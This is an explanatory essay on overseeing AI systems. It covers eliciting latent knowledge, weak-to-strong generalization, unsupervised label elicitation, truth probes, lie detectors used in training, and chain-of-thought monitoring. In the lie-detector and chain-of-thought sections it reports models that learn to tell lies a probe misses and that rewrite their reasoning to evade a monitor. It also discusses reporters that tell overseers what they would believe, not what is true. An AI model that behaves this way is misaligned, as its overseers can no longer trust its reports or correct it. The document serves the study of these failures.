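*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to her. Some sequences stop a thief, but others let him tamper with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond after he has taken it. To predict that video, the system must have worked out that the camera would stop showing the real room, so in a usable sense it knows the diamond is gone.

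The owner would like to ask the system whether the diamond is safe. She trains an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions using the system's internal computations. She can supply answers only for simple cases in which she is sure what happened, and she hopes the reporter's answers will stay honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would give the same answers in the simple cases. The "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into terms she understands. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

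Suppose the forum developer trains a reporter on 100 old patches. Ten of them leak, but she noticed only six and labelled the other four as safe. A direct translator that identifies every leak disagrees with her labels on those four patches, while a human simulator disagrees on none, so training favours the simulator. If she used only patches she had labelled correctly, both reporters would fit the labels perfectly, so training would still not favour the honest one.

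Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case. They don't claim that training will produce the simulator, but a plausible chance that it could is enough for them to keep looking. Adding more cameras doesn't satisfy them either, because a capable system may find plans that fool every camera.

### Students that outperform their teachers

How often a model copies its overseer's mistakes is partly a question for experiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a small model. They trained this "teacher" on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger "student" on the teacher's imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the student on correct labels, to see how well it could do. The share of the performance gap recovered is

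(student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the performance of the copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher exactly would recover none of it.

The students and teachers were models from the GPT-4 family, and the students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest teachers but over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. The results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%. This result matters most for reward design because reward models perform the same task.

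A student can correct its teacher because it already learned the relevant concept in its original training, and the labels only need to show which concept to use. The teacher's mistakes may also be hard for the student to learn. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones, although the researchers trained all of them to imitate the teacher.

Students still copied some of their teachers' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with a teacher that is right 70% of the time on exactly 70% of yes-or-no questions. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. When the student was much larger than the teacher, it often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance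 gap on the language benchmarks, but finding that point requires correct labels.

One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when teacher and student were similar in size. Another remedy was to train a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. This helped with chess, but barely helped with the language benchmarks and did not help with people's preferences.

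### When the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement that remains between them after training. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. The disagreement comes from the teacher's labels that the student could not fit during training. A student that could reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes would end up agreeing with the teacher completely and would not improve on it.

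Whether the student can reproduce the mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose the forum developer mislabels one patch in ten at random. Nothing in the code predicts which ones, so the best simple rule for matching her labels is still whether the patch leaks. If she instead misses every leak that involves a deleted account, a capable student can learn to make the same exception and match her labels perfectly.

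Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang and others in which strong models behaved well on prompts their weak supervisor understood but remained misaligned on those it didn't. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible theoretical conclusion, that the teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated and the student should not train so long that it overfits the teacher's labels.

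Burns and colleagues expect human mistakes to be easier for a model to copy than a small model's mistakes. A future system will probably represent how people think in detail, because it will have been trained on so much human writing, whereas the student models in their experiments may have had no existing representation of how a small model errs. The student models' training data also included many examples of people doing the tasks well, so the relevant knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out.

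### Letting the model find its own labels

If the overseer's labels point to the wrong concept, she could do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a set of examples so that the labels make sense together. They give each complete set of labels a score:

score = α · Σ log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples) − contradictions

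The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that all the labels follow one concept. If the model gives each of four labels a 90% chance, the sum is −0.42, and at 60% each it is −2.04. Giving every example the same label might score even higher, so the method also penalises contradictions, such as labelling both "patch A is safer than patch B" and "patch B is safer than patch A" as true. The number α sets the balance between the sum and this penalty.

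Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and improves them step by step. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up, and sometimes even if the score goes down, which helps it escape from a bad start. With the standard settings, the chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 points is 61% at the beginning and about 2% after 1,000 steps.

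Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels. The table compares the models' accuracy after this training with their accuracy after training on other labels.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
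| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The blog posts come closest to a case in which the model knows more than its overseer. Five human annotators were right only 60% of the time on test examples, and prompting the model with their labels did not bring out its full ability.

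The researchers also used the method to train a reward model from 5,000 unlabelled pairs of answers, then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But the scores came from the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with that reward model rather than with ground truth.

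The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Anthropic adds that the basic method doesn't work with long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples at once. A patch and the files around it would be a long input.

### Which concept the labels follow

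Good results on these tasks may not require much hidden knowledge. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, found that showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. The examples seem to help mainly by making the task clear. Feeding the model's predictions back to it as examples, and removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap. Correct labels regained a clear advantage with about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, probably because training then taught the models something new.

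They also had trouble reproducing Wen and colleagues' results. In one attempt with the published code, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the algorithm had finished 256 examples. The misconceptions test was also flawed. Its rule against contradictions grouped together the answers that were really true and those that were really false, so one obviously false answer could reveal the labels of several others.

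A deeper problem is that truth may not be the most prominent concept in the data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used several methods, including a stand-in for Wen and colleagues' algorithm, which would have taken more compute. When they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation reduced accuracy much less. When they asked whether politicians' claims were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the claims by political leaning instead.

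What people would believe is also a prominent concept, and labels based on it are predictable and rarely contradict one another. If developers usually approve short patches with passing tests, a model might label patches by whether a developer would approve them instead of whether they are sound. The labels would look coherent, and the developer would agree with most of them. Removing the developer's labels therefore doesn't rule out the human simulator.

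*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the same dependence mathematically. It argues that debate, repeated self-labelling and Wen and colleagues' method all exactly or approximately maximise the joint probability of a model's answers. This works if the pretrained model's predictions approximate the process that generated the data well. But a misconception common in the training text could make a false set of answers more coherent than a true one.

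### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe, like the one Wong and colleagues used as a monitor, estimates a property from these activations. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. With activations of 0.9 and 0.3 and weights of 2 and −1, the total is 1.5, which converts to a probability of 82%. A real probe uses thousands of activations, and researchers fit its weights to examples with known answers, such as true and false statements.

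Some probes need no labels, such as contrast-consistent search, which Burns and others introduced in 2022. It makes two versions of each question, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and looks for weights that give them confident, opposite scores. Truth fits this pattern, but so does any other property that flips with the answer, such as whether a character in the prompt would agree. In Wen and colleagues' tests, this kind of probe chose the more helpful answer 53% of the time, compared with 68% for their own method.

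Another option is to fit the probe to easy cases and hope that it works on hard ones, as the vault's owner does with her reporter. Canavan and colleagues fitted one to simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested how well it separated safe computer commands from malicious ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is surprisingly good for a probe trained without any commands, but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Methods that relied on unlabelled commands never exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of those commands were safe. A developer looking for rare leaks would have similarly lopsided data.

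The methods also gave answers with about as much confidence on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people most need these methods where they have no correct labels to test them on.

### Lie detectors in training

A probe that detects false statements could help an overseer score an agent's work. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this use in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information the assistant has. In one conversation, a company's finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. In the truthful answer, the assistant admits that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and in the deceptive one it denies any problem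 and reports that usage is up.

They fitted a probe to 5% of the examples, with correct labels, and used it to help score the rest. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the probe caught −1 and a lie that it missed 2. The last figure represents a hurried overseer who prefers the pleasant answer unless something warns her. If the probe catches a share d of lies, a randomly chosen lie is worth

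2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

on average. That is less than the truth is worth whenever d is above one third, so a probe that catches 60% of lies ought to be good enough.

Models trained with reinforcement learning lied more than 85% of the time when the probe caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the data. They learned to tell the kinds of lies that the probe missed, for which d is close to zero. One model trained with a probe that caught 57% of lies lied 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the probe caught 95%.

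The outcome also depended on the penalty for diverging from the original model. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty pushed the rate of lying towards zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies about 90% of the time. At the weakest setting, every answer followed the same odd template, which began with a statement that the model was responding with caution. The training method affected the outcome too. Direct preference optimization trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, so the model can't try out lies and learn which ones work. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time with realistic probes.

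Cundy and Gleave recommend using lie detectors in training only if the probe catches over 90% of lies, the model is strongly penalized for diverging from an honest model, exploration is low, and a separate monitor checks for evasion. Their models had already learned to be honest before the experiment, which may have helped. They note that the incentive to lie never goes away, because an undetected lie still receives the highest reward. More capable systems might need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

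The probe in this experiment read the activations of the original model, so the model in training could evade it only by choosing different words. When a detector reads the activations of the model in training, training can change those activations too. This happened in Wong and colleagues' experiments, but in Jiang and colleagues' experiments the activations did not change enough to evade the classifier.

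A lie detector also addresses only part of the problem of hidden quality. If the forum agent submits the quick patch and makes no claim about privacy, there may be no lie to detect. The developer would need a probe for whether the agent thinks the patch leaks. She could fit one only with patches whose leaks she already knew about.

### Detectors that stay out of training

If a detector is used to penalise a behaviour during training, the agent may stop the behaviour or learn to evade the detector. Either way, the detector stops flagging the behaviour, so the developer can't use it to tell which happened. She could keep a second detector out of training and use it only to test the finished model. But if the two detectors have the same blind spots, an agent that has learned to evade the first may also evade the second.

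She also has to decide what to do when the second detector flags a model. If she discards the model and trains another until one passes, she is selecting on that detector too, though far more weakly. Suppose the detector passes every honest model and 10% of deceptive ones. If half of all training runs produce an honest model, about 9% of the models that pass are deceptive. If only one run in 20 does, about two thirds are.

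The same argument applies to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers often find the clearest signs of cheating there. Cundy and Gleave describe an experiment by Baker and others that penalised reasoning in which the model planned to exploit its reward. The model changed what it wrote to avoid triggering the monitor. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* likewise cautions that a reward that depends on the reasoning may teach a model to write misleading reasoning.

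OpenAI's stated practice, as of September 2026, is therefore to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that help set the reward. But graders accidentally saw it in some of the training for recent models. OpenAI examined whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

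Keeping the reasoning out of the reward means the grader misses any warnings in it. If the forum agent writes in its reasoning that the quick patch may expose private threads, the patch still earns 0.95. But the developer, or a monitor whose verdict doesn't affect the reward, can read the warning and stop the patch before anyone merges it.
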